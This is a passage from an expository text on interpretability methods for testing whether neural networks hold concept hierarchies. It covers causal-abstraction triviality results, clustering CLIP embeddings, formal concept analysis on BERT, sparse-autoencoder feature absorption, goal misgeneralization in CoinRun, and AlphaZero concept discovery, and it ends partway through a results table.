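Russell conceded the point in a letter. The same argument applies to the claim that an agent's network contains the hierarchy in which apple and pear fall under fruit, and fruit under food. If the claim is only that some relation among the activations has this shape, we can satisfy it by picking any four activations, naming them after the four classes, and listing the three pairs the hierarchy needs. We could do the same with a network with random weights, or with any four distinct objects.

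An obvious reply is that the relation has to be one of cause and effect. In the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that this does not help. In simplified form:

1. A rock that is exposed to its surroundings is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
2. Suppose that over five minutes a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, A.
3. We can define the rock as being in state A when it is in any of the physical states it has in minutes one, three and five, and in state B when it is in any of those it has in minutes two and four.
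4. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next.
5. So the rock runs the program, and by other definitions it runs any other program of the same length.

Putnam extended the argument from rocks to things with inputs and outputs, such as the foraging agent. Anything that produces the right outputs would then count as having every internal organisation that could produce them. If he is right, both of the spectators' accounts would be true of any agent that plays as this one does, so they had nothing to disagree about.

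David Chalmers answered in 1996 that the definitions of A and B cover only what actually happened to the rock, whereas a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances, for instance if the second state had been A. He added that when a program's state has several components, each must correspond to a separate part of the object. Interchange interventions seem to meet both requirements, because they create the other circumstances and observe the result, and an alignment gives every variable its own set of activations. But if the researcher may transform the activations before dividing them up, the second requirement becomes much less restrictive.

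### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a result much like Putnam's for interchange interventions. They allow any reversible transformation of each layer's activations, however complicated. Every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
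2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The abstraction in question is perfect for all swaps that copy values produced by real inputs, including values from runs that themselves involved swaps.

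The transformation in the proof works like an enormous lookup table. Every input has its own pattern of activations, so the table can map each pattern to the value of each variable, stored in a separate slot. A swap then creates a combination of slot values that may match no real input. The table must map this combination back to activations, but nothing determines which ones, so they can be any that make the network give the algorithm's output. There are always enough of these, because each output has uncountably many suitable activation settings and there are only countably many combinations of slot values.

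The hungry foraging agent could use an algorithm that has no variable for food. The algorithm checks whether the object is either an apple or a stone, then whether it is either an apple or a log, and the agent eats if the two answers agree.

| Object | Apple or stone? | Apple or log? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | Yes | Eat |
| Pear | No | No | Eat |
| Stone | Yes | No | Pass by |
| Log | No | Yes | Pass by |

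If the agent plays correctly and meets the other conditions, some transformation makes this algorithm fit perfectly, even though no one would expect an agent to choose its meals this way. Copying the answer to "Apple or stone?" from an apple run into a pear run will then make the agent refuse the pear, which matches the table. So if any transformation is allowed, a perfect score for the algorithm with *is food* isn't evidence that the agent uses that algorithm.

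The agent whose middle layers give apples and pears exactly the same activations violates the second condition, and no transformation could recover the difference between them. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly meet this condition before training.

Proving that such a transformation exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it, so the researchers also trained transformations of different kinds. In one task, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to output "true" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. The natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. The scores for this algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer with linear transformations but were nearly perfect in every layer with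 complicated ones, so the drop could not show that the information was missing from the third layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complicated transformation scored over 80 per cent.

The other main task used Pythia language models, which had to continue texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm's only variable records the order in which the names appear. Complicated transformations scored 100 per cent on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. Such scores are possible because the transformation, which operates in the middle of the network during every swap, can learn to supply the right answer itself.

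In practice, complicated transformations did not fit every algorithm. An algorithm for the comparison task that stores the identity of the first object scored about 50 per cent with every kind of transformation. The researchers attribute this to the transformation still being too weak, since the network's activations seemed to contain the object's identity.

### What it costs to restrict the mapping

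One reply is to allow only linear or other simple transformations. This restriction distinguished the agent with separate habits from the one with a shared food signal. It also gives sensible results for the largest Pythia model tested, which started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The score of the linear transformation rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while a complicated transformation scored almost perfectly from the beginning.

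Restricting the test to linear transformations assumes that networks store concepts linearly, which may be false. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. If a linear transformation finds no variable for food, the agent may not use one, or may store it in another form. Researchers also can't learn how a network stores concepts from a test that assumes the answer. Newman considered a similar reply on Russell's behalf, that only "real" relations should count and not arbitrary lists of pairs. He pointed out that we would then have to know something about the relations besides their structure.

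Simplicity is also a matter of degree. A more flexible transformation will usually score higher, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. Researchers never settled the same question about the size of probes. Even the linear transformations sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, which suggests that they too had learned part of it. A researcher can at least check her choice with a control. If the transformations she allows fit "apple or stone" as well as they fit food, they are too flexible.

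**Unseen inputs.** One can also require the mapping to work on new inputs, since a lookup table has no entries for inputs its maker did not foresee. When Sutter and colleagues trained a transformation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the score was low. But when the new sentences used familiar names, the random models still scored high. The researcher has to decide how different the new inputs should be, and her conclusion may depend on that choice. With twenty foods in the game, for example, she could fit the mapping on eighteen and test it on swaps that involve the other two.

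A strict version of this requirement can reject real but limited representations. BERT's activations seemed to represent the relation between words in one area of vocabulary, and a mapping fitted there might well fail elsewhere. An agent might use one food signal for fruit and another for mushrooms. A failure on mushrooms would then show that the mapping does not cover all food, but the agent could still have a class that includes apples and pears.

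**Several tasks.** Suppose the agent also has to carry food, and nothing else, back to a nest. The researcher fits the mapping for *is food* on the agent's decisions to eat, then makes the same swaps, with the mapping unchanged, while the agent is choosing what to carry. A mapping that only triggers eating should fail, because carrying depends on different later calculations. If copying the food value into the agent's representation of a stone makes the agent eat the stone when hungry and carry it when full, the value is much more likely to represent food. The mapping is fitted on eating alone because one fitted on both tasks at once could rely on a separate shortcut for each.

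This requirement comes closest to the reason for having general classes, which is that one class can serve many purposes. But testing it takes an agent with at least two uses for the same class, and the original foraging agent only eats. Both tasks must also put the same things in the class. An agent that can carry apples but not melons has good reason to group them differently for carrying, so a mapping could fail even though the agent uses a concept of food whenever it eats.

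## Extracting a hierarchy from the network itself

Every test so far looked in a network for classes that people had chosen, such as WordNet's mammals or the designer's definition of food. Researchers can instead extract a hierarchy from the network and then compare it with a human one, which may expose groupings that nobody would have thought to test for. For example, a vision model might group cats with dogs because both often appear indoors, not because both are mammals.

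### Clustering classes into a tree

In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) extracted class trees from CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images. CLIP turns an image or a text into a vector, and its training moves an image's vector towards that of its caption. To classify a new image, one compares its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck", and picks the closest.

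The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. They built the tree from the bottom up:

1. Compute a vector for each of the ten classes from a word or phrase.
2. Merge the two closest classes into a group, and keep merging the closest classes or groups until only one group is left.
3. Represent each group by the average of its members' vectors.
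4. Name each group after the concept whose own vector is closest to that average.

The candidate names came from ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday facts. They included everything it links to a member of the group by "is a", "part of", "made of", "has a" or "has property". Because not all of these relations are "is a", a parent in such a tree can be a material or a property instead of a class. In one of the weaker trees, classifying an object meant deciding first whether it was a "vehicle" and then whether it was "meat".

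To test a tree, the researchers used it to classify pictures. They started at the top and at each branch moved to the child whose vector was closer to the picture's. If the tree matches the way CLIP arranges the classes, this method should give nearly the same answers as comparing the picture with all ten classes directly.

| Accuracy (per cent) | Class name alone, direct | Class name alone, through the tree | "A photo of a …", direct | "A photo of a …", through the tree |
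|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70 | 46 | 69 | 67 |
| ViT-B/32 | 87 | 82 | 89 | 85 |
| ViT-L/14 | 91 | 85 | 95 | 92 |

For ResNet-50, changing the phrase used for the classes hardly affects direct accuracy, but it changes the tree's accuracy by 21 points, so the same network produced both a poor tree and a good one. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Keser and colleagues searched for the best clustering settings without cross-validating them.

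They then tested the models against a published tree for the ten classes. They named its parent categories with WordNet or GPT-4 and added those names to each class's phrase, so that "cat" might become "animal, pet, cat". ViT-L/14's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 52 with WordNet's names and 54 with GPT-4's. The models got most pictures wrong in classes with technical parents such as "non-mammalian vertebrate", and the researchers conclude that the models' knowledge either conflicts with those parts of the tree or lacks them. But a strange phrase could confuse CLIP regardless of what it has learned about vertebrates. A control with equally technical but false parents would help, since a model that has learned the hierarchy should do worse with those than with the true ones.

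### Larger trees and human ontologies

Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, extended the method to 13 models and four image collections. They computed the class vectors from text, images or both, and took the parents' names from WordNet. They measured faithfulness as the accuracy through the tree divided by the direct accuracy.

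| | Classes | Longest path in the tree (average) | Direct accuracy (per cent) | Accuracy through the tree (per cent) | Faithfulness (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6 | 87 | 82 | 94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 21 | 63 | 35 | 55 |
| CUB (bird species) | 200 | 25 | 49 | 22 | 37 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 51 | 68 | 18 | 26 |

Some of the decline comes from depth alone, because errors accumulate over a long path, as they did in the chains that Sakata and colleagues' maps produced. But not all the errors come near the end. On ImageNet, the average picture followed only 39 per cent of the correct path.

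The researchers therefore let the procedure stop early when no child was close enough to the picture. A picture of a coach, which is not one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, could then end at "vehicle" instead of "horse". On the three larger collections, early stopping brought the answers closer to the last correct point in the extracted tree, but not closer to the true class in SUMO, a general ontology written by people. On ImageNet, the answers averaged 4.4 links from the true class with early stopping and 4.0 without it.

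To compare whole trees with SUMO and two other ontologies, Schwalbe and colleagues look up, for every node of the extracted tree, the most specific class in the ontology that covers all the leaves below it. They then score each link between a parent and a child by the number of steps δ between their two classes in the ontology:

score = min(1, 2/δ),

or 0 if no path leads from the parent's class down to the child's. The tree's consistency is the average over its links. The 13 models averaged between 0.77 and 0.89, depending on the ontology.

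A bad tree can also get numbers this high. Suppose a network groups apple with stone and pear with log. In the ontology, apple and pear fall under fruit, fruit under food, and food under "thing", while stone and log fall directly under "thing". The most specific class that covers both apple and stone is "thing", as it is for pear and log and for all four together. The links from the two groups to the root therefore join "thing" to itself, which we can count as a perfect match with a score of 1. The links to stone and log are one step each and also score 1, while the links to apple and pear are three steps each and score 2/3. The average is 0.89, even though both groups are wrong. The correct grouping scores 1, only 0.11 more, so a tester needs the scores of random trees to interpret any result.

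Schwalbe and colleagues do give a random baseline for another measure, which counts the changes needed to turn one tree into another. They divide this count by the number of changes needed to delete the first tree and build the second from nothing, so identical trees score 0. Random trees with 100 to 1,000 leaves score about 0.5. The researchers compared the tree from each model's image vectors with the tree from its text vectors, and the average for each of the 13 models was between 0.56 and 0.65. By this measure, the two trees from one model are no more alike than random trees.

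The researchers also report a trade-off between accuracy and agreement with human ontologies. Over 156 runs, the correlation between direct accuracy and consistency with SUMO was −0.46. However, the runs include all four image collections, and one of them, CUB, contains only birds. Almost any tree of birds agrees well with SUMO, and bird species are hard to tell apart, so CUB alone could produce much of the correlation. Moreover, the most accurate model, SigLIP 384, was also the most consistent with SUMO and with Yago, another of the ontologies.

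Finally, Schwalbe and colleagues tried to correct the hierarchy by training a small network to move a model's vectors so that the distances between classes matched a chosen tree. On CIFAR-10, they moved four models towards the nearest trees that SUMO allows. This closed between 11 and 29 per cent of the gap on average and lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points. The same procedure moved vectors towards trees in which two classes, such as frog and automobile, had swapped places. A corrected hierarchy therefore reflects the tree the researchers chose and is not evidence of what the original model had learned.

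### Whether the tree belongs to the network

Clustering turns any ten vectors into a tree with nine groups, even if the vectors are random numbers. It also guarantees inclusion, because every member of a small group is also a member of the larger group that contains it. So neither the tree nor its nesting is evidence that the network has a hierarchy.

Even a correct tree may come from something other than knowledge of categories. Suppose the foraging agent's activations order objects only by brightness, with pear at 0, apple at 1, stone at 2.1 and log at 3.3. Pear and apple are closest, so they merge first. Stone's average distance to those two is 1.6, but its distance to log is only 1.2, so stone and log merge next. This gives a tree with apple and pear on one branch and stone and log on the other. A researcher who looked up a name for the first branch might well find "fruit", even though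 the activations reflect only brightness.

A tester can check for this problem before she clusters anything by comparing the distances within every set of three classes. In a tree whose leaves are all equally far from the top, the two largest of the three distances are equal. If the tree groups apple with pear, for instance, both are equally far from stone. On the brightness scale, the distances among pear, apple and stone are 1, 1.1 and 2.1, which no such tree could produce. The tester can then compare the result with that of an untrained copy of the network.

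She can also check whether the tree stays the same when she obtains the vectors differently. ResNet-50's tree depended heavily on the wording, and in all 13 models the image tree disagreed with the text tree. Broad groupings, such as animals and vehicles, may still be stable. But when a model's two trees hardly match, it is hard to argue that either full binary tree, with a parent for every pair it merges, is the model's own hierarchy. CLIP also doesn't need the parents to classify a picture, since it compares the picture with all the classes at once.

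### Formal concept analysis

Clustering gives every class a single parent. Formal concept analysis allows several, so an apple can be classed as both a fruit and a round thing. It starts from a table of objects and attributes instead of distances.

| | Restores energy | Comes from a tree | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | × | × | × |
| Pear | × | × | |
| Stone | | | × |
| Log | | × | |

For a set of objects A, let A′ be the set of all attributes they share. For a set of attributes B, let B′ be the set of all objects that have every attribute in B. The pair (A, B) is a formal concept if A′ = B and B′ = A.

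Apple and pear share two attributes, restoring energy and coming from a tree, and no other object has both, so they form a concept. Pear alone does not form one, because apple also has both of pear's attributes. The table yields five concepts.

| Objects | Shared attributes | Possible name |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, pear, stone, log | None | Thing |
| Apple, pear, log | Comes from a tree | Tree product |
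| Apple, stone | Round | Round thing |
| Apple, pear | Restores energy, comes from a tree | Fruit |
| Apple | All three | Apple |

One concept lies below another if its objects are a subset of the other's. A concept therefore inherits all the attributes of the concepts above it. "Apple" is below both "fruit" and "round thing", so the structure is a lattice instead of a tree.

Restoring energy does not define a concept of its own, because everything in the table that restores energy also comes from a tree. An agent on the original grid would experience this same coincidence of fruit and food. If we add a loaf of bread, which restores energy but doesn't come from a tree, a sixth concept appears, with apple, pear and bread as its objects.

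Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, filled in such tables from BERT, which predicts missing words. They used sentence patterns with a gap for an object and a gap for an attribute, such as "The … is an animal that can …". With "eagle" in the first gap, BERT gives each word a probability for the second. Xiong and Staab combined three patterns by taking the average or the maximum, which gives a value p for every pair, and marked a cross wherever

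(log p − log p_min) / (log p_max − log p_min) > α.

Here p_min and p_max are the smallest and largest values in the table, and α is a threshold. Suppose p_min is 0.0001 and p_max is 0.1. If "fly" has a probability of 0.01 for an eagle and "swim" has 0.001, their scores are 0.67 and 0.33. With α at 0.5, the eagle flies but does not swim. With α at 0.3, it does both, so the lattice places it in a class with the ducks. The researchers found that a threshold of about 0.6 worked best.

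Their method ranked the correct answer first for 75 per cent of the pairs of region and official language, compared with 25 per cent for a baseline that used the distance between BERT's activations for the two words. For animals and their behaviours, it ranked the correct answer first for 8 per cent of pairs and in the top ten for about half. A low first-place score may be partly unavoidable for behaviours, because an animal can do many things and only one can rank first.

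The researchers also tested whether the tables put objects in the right concepts. On a measure that penalizes both missed members and false ones, the best scores were 0.71 for regions, 0.65 for animals and 0.61 for diseases and their symptoms, the last from BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text. The evidence for animals is mixed, because the distance baseline did about as well as the new method on a second measure, scoring 0.38 to 0.40 while the new method scored 0.38 to 0.42. Because the new method needs no list of classes, it can also produce classes that have no name, such as the regions where both German and French are official languages.

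Xiong and Staab's results support the claim that BERT's predictions contain much of the information in the table. This is weaker than their description of BERT as implicitly doing formal concept analysis, because the program that built the lattice found the concepts and their order, and it would have built a lattice from a random table too. They also prove that if every sentence states one true pair of object and attribute, merely counting the pairs is enough to recover the table as the number of sentences grows. Counts of words that occur together were likewise enough to produce the geometry that Nava and Wyart studied.

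A tester could apply the method to the foraging agent by using the agent's behaviour as attributes. On the original grid, the only useful attribute is "eats it when hungry", which applies to apples and pears but not to stones or logs. The resulting lattice has two concepts, one for all objects and one for apples and pears. The agent with separate habits and the agent with a shared food signal produce the same lattice.

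### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering and formal concept analysis both need a list of objects or classes to start with. Sparse autoencoders instead look for concepts in the activations themselves. They rest on the idea that a network can represent far more concepts than it has activations in a layer, by giving each concept its own direction and having only a few active at once. The autoencoder is a second, small network that learns a long list of such directions. It rewrites the activations x as a list of strengths f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from them:

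f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ replaces negative numbers by zero. Each entry of f is called a feature, and it "fires" when it is above zero. The matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. A common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty, whose weight is λ, keeps most features at zero.

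Researchers work out what a feature represents by examining the inputs on which it fires. Hierarchies cause trouble because the penalty favours using few features, and whenever a specific concept is present, so is the general one. As the list gets longer, a feature for punctuation may split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation as a whole. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when the list doubles in length, only a third of the features in the longer list represent new concepts.

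In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a failure they call feature absorption, which is harder to notice than splitting. A general feature still fires in most of the cases it applies to, but not in a few where a more specific feature has taken over its role.

### A food feature that ignores apples

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on the foraging agent and finds a feature that fires on pears and almost never on stones or logs. She labels it "food". Another feature fires on apples. She then tests both features and a linear probe for food on 300 turns with a pear ahead and 300 with an apple ahead.

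| Turns on which it fires | 300 pears | 300 apples |
|---|---|---|
| "Food" feature | 290 | 5 |
| "Apple" feature | 0 | 298 |
| Linear probe for food | 297 | 296 |

The probe shows that the activations contain the food direction on nearly all apple turns. The autoencoder represents that direction through its apple feature, so its food feature fires on at most 5 of the 298 turns on which the apple feature fires, or less than 2 per cent. If she tests for inclusion by counting these turns, she might wrongly conclude that the agent treats apples and food as separate classes.

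The training penalty explains why. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, let food be the direction (1, 0) and let an apple's activations be (1, 1), the sum of the food direction and a perpendicular direction that distinguishes apples. All directions in the autoencoder's list have length 1. The autoencoder can reconstruct an apple by firing "food" and "apple-specific", each with strength 1, for a total of 2. It can also use a single feature that points along (1, 1), with strength √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has the lower penalty, so training favours an apple feature that includes food and a food feature that stays off when there is an apple.

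Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a simulation with four concepts. When each concept occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When they let one concept occur only together with another, the feature for the more general concept stopped firing whenever the more specific one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

For language models, the researchers used spelling, where the right answer is known for every word. An autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction aligned with a linear probe for "starts with S" only about a fifth as well as the first feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the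 largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model was evidently using information about S that came from the "short" feature.

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and in three language models. It was more frequent when the autoencoder had a longer list of features and was pushed harder to use few of them at once. No autoencoder matched the linear probes at recognising first letters. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases in which the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place. The general concept, "starts with S", is present whenever the specific one, "short", is present, and that is the relation that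 matters here, even though the two are not a class and a subclass of things in the world.

Absorption could also become a way to find hierarchies. The apple feature's direction contains the food direction, but the food feature's direction contains nothing specific to apples. Chanin and colleagues suggest using such asymmetries to detect which feature is more general, though they note that the asymmetries may have other causes. Class relations are also asymmetric, so an asymmetry would at least suit them better than a distance, which is the same in both directions.

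### Autoencoders designed for hierarchies

Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent absorption by changing what the autoencoder has to do. Their design takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. The first few features must reconstruct the activations as well as they can alone, then a larger set that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full list. For list sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the main part of the loss is

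Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features only.

In the apple example, suppose the smallest list contains "food" and the apple feature comes later. If "food" does not fire on an apple, the smallest list reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), with an error of 2. If it fires, the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the error is 1. Absorption now adds 1 to the error and reduces the penalty by (2 − 1.41)λ = 0.59λ, so it no longer lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 1.7.

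On simulated data with a tree of concepts, the nested autoencoder's general features fired no matter which of their children was present, and its feature directions closely matched the true ones. An ordinary autoencoder with the same number of features showed absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on cases that have a more specific feature. In a small language model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder with 300 features had one for female words that fired on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 features, the feature for female words no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. On Gemma-2-2B, when autoencoders used an average of 40 active features per token, the nested design had much less absorption than ordinary ones but slightly worse reconstructions.

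However, the design forces features to be general. The earliest features are those that reduce the error most, which need not be the highest in a class hierarchy. If nine turns out of ten showed an apple, the smallest list might well start with an apple feature. The nesting also offers no protection when a general feature and a specific one always enter at the same step, because no smaller list contains one without the other. Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing the list sizes at random during training, which makes it less likely that the two features always enter together.

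*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies the nested design outside language, to the vectors of a recommender system, which learns from user behavior rather than text. It relies on earlier results from language models for the claim that nesting reduces absorption.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) argues that nested lists are not enough. It adapts Park and colleagues' claim about parents and children, calling a hierarchy conditionally orthogonal if concepts at different levels have perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level may overlap. In its tests on artificial trees, existing autoencoders, including nested ones, failed to reproduce this pattern faithfully. This need not contradict Bussmann and colleagues' good results, because the trees were designed to vary in how similar siblings, such as apples and pears, were to each other.

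The proposed alternative chooses features one at a time, by a method called matching pursuit:

1. Find the feature whose direction best matches the activations.
2. Subtract its contribution.
3. Repeat with what is left, for a fixed number of steps.

The remainder after each step is perpendicular to the feature just chosen, so the next feature has to describe something else. Suppose the activations for an apple are (1, 0.8), and the list contains (1, 0) for food and (0, 1) for what distinguishes apples. The food feature matches better, so it fires first, leaving (0, 0.8) for the other. In the tests on artificial trees, only this design preserved both the similarity between siblings and the separation between levels. It also found features in vision models that ordinary autoencoders missed.

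Choosing features in sequence does not by itself rule out absorption. If the list also contained a merged feature along (1, 0.8), that feature would match the apple perfectly and fire first, leaving nothing for the food feature to represent. Whether the food feature fires on apples therefore depends on which directions the autoencoder has learned, so a tester should compare the food feature with a linear probe on each kind of food before relying on it.

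## When the agent's concepts do not match the ontology

A hierarchy extracted from a network rarely matches a human one exactly, and a single agreement score doesn't show why. Two human classes may have coincided throughout the agent's training, so it couldn't learn to tell them apart. The agent may divide things more finely or more coarsely than people do. It may perform just as well with a different set of concepts, or use a concept that people have no word for. Each possibility needs its own experiment and affects whether people can translate the agent's concepts into human ones.

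### Classes that coincide in training

If every food in the foraging game is red and nothing else is, an agent that eats whatever is red does exactly as well as one that eats whatever is food. No amount of training on these levels will distinguish the two agents.

Something similar happened to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

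The agent's success rate alone would not have revealed this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a rerun of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because a player heading right often touches the coin in passing. The trained agent's small advantage may reflect only its skill at staying alive, not a goal of getting the coin.

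Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agent had learned to pursue. The agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest next to the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Apparently the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to assign a high value to the wall, so the two parts had learned different things in place of "coin". A probe might still find the coin in the agent's activations, since these experiments tested only what the agent does with it.

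In another experiment, the two features that coincided were both visual. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then faced a maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer meant "line" and not "yellow thing", and the training levels fit both goals. A tester can run the same kind of test with food by freezing the agent's weights and offering it red stones and green pears.

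More varied training often helps. When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the CoinRun agents ignored the coin far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But a little variation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with cheese placed somewhere in a region near the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on the location until that region was quite large.

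### Finer and coarser lines

An agent can also have a concept close to the ontology's but divide it differently. Suppose apples and pears each come in two sizes, and all four combinations are equally common. A tester who knows how the agent groups the fruit can measure how much uncertainty about the kind of fruit remains once she knows the agent's group, and how much uncertainty about the group remains once she knows the kind.

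| How the agent groups the fruit | Uncertainty about the kind, given the group | Uncertainty about the group, given the kind | Compared with the ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small apples, large apples, small pears, large pears | 0 bits | 1 bit | Finer |
| All fruit together | 1 bit | 0 bits | Coarser |
| Small fruit, large fruit | 1 bit | 1 bit | The lines cross |

If the agent divides things more finely than the ontology does, the tester can recover "apple" by merging two of the agent's groups. If it divides them more coarsely, no rule can recover "apple" from the agent's group alone, although the tester can still recover "fruit". If the agent's boundaries cross the ontology's, neither set of groups can be recovered from the other.

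The tester first has to find the agent's groups without imposing her own. *Asking without Telling* (2020) offers a method called latent subclass learning. She trains a probe to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is food ahead, but the probe must first assign the input to one of several subclasses that she never labels, and base its answer on that assignment. If apples end up in one subclass and pears in another, that distinction is easy to read from the activations, even though she gave both the same label.

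In the language models BERT and ELMo, the method recovered some familiar categories, such as whether a name belongs to a person. It also found distinctions that the standard categories lack, such as one between large and small numbers. It is still an open question how much the subclasses depend on the probe's design. As with any probe, the tester would also need an intervention to find out whether the agent uses these distinctions.

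### Two ways to play the same game

Two players take turns to choose a number from 1 to 9, and neither may choose a number that has already gone. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. One player adds. The other has never learned to add, and plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) on this board:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers in the square do. So the two players can play each other through an interpreter who turns numbers into squares, without either finding out that the other is playing a different game. If both play perfectly, a record of their moves won't show who is playing which game.

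Their concepts are still different. The adding player can easily say whether 3 is even, and the other player can easily say whether two squares are next to each other. However, a probe might not detect this difference, because the four corners of the board hold all its even numbers, 2, 4, 6 and 8. A probe for "corner" would therefore succeed on an adding network that represented only whether a number is even.

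Changing the rules separates the two players better. If the winning total becomes 16, the adding player needs only a small adjustment, while the other has to memorise eight new patterns, none of which is a straight line. If diagonals stop counting, the other player adjusts easily, but the adding player has to learn that 2 + 5 + 8 and 4 + 5 + 6 no longer win. A tester can retrain two networks briefly on each new version and compare how fast they learn. The same method would work on a foraging agent that passes every test on the original grid but might classify objects by something other than what they are, such as how far it is worth walking to reach them.

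Every concept one of the two players uses can be translated into the other's terms. "Straight line" becomes "three numbers that add up to 15", but "next to" can only be translated as a list of pairs of numbers. If the mapping is flexible enough, a tester can find almost any structure in a network, so whether a translation is short and still works when the rules change matters more than whether one exists.

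### Concepts without a word

In all these cases people could name what the agent had learned. McGrath and colleagues used probing to find human concepts in AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, but it may also have concepts that chess players lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

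AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected, and assumed that some concept explained the preference. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are a layer's activations after t moves of the preferred and the rejected line, they looked for the vector v with the smallest ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of its entries, for which

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

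Minimising this sum makes most of the entries zero. (As printed, the conditions also allow an all-zero vector, so the program presumably included a margin.) If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

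The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those for human games spanned 7,857. The filter kept a concept only if its vector could be rebuilt more accurately from the AlphaZero activations than from the human ones, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but a human player may still have thought of it.

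Each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
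| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
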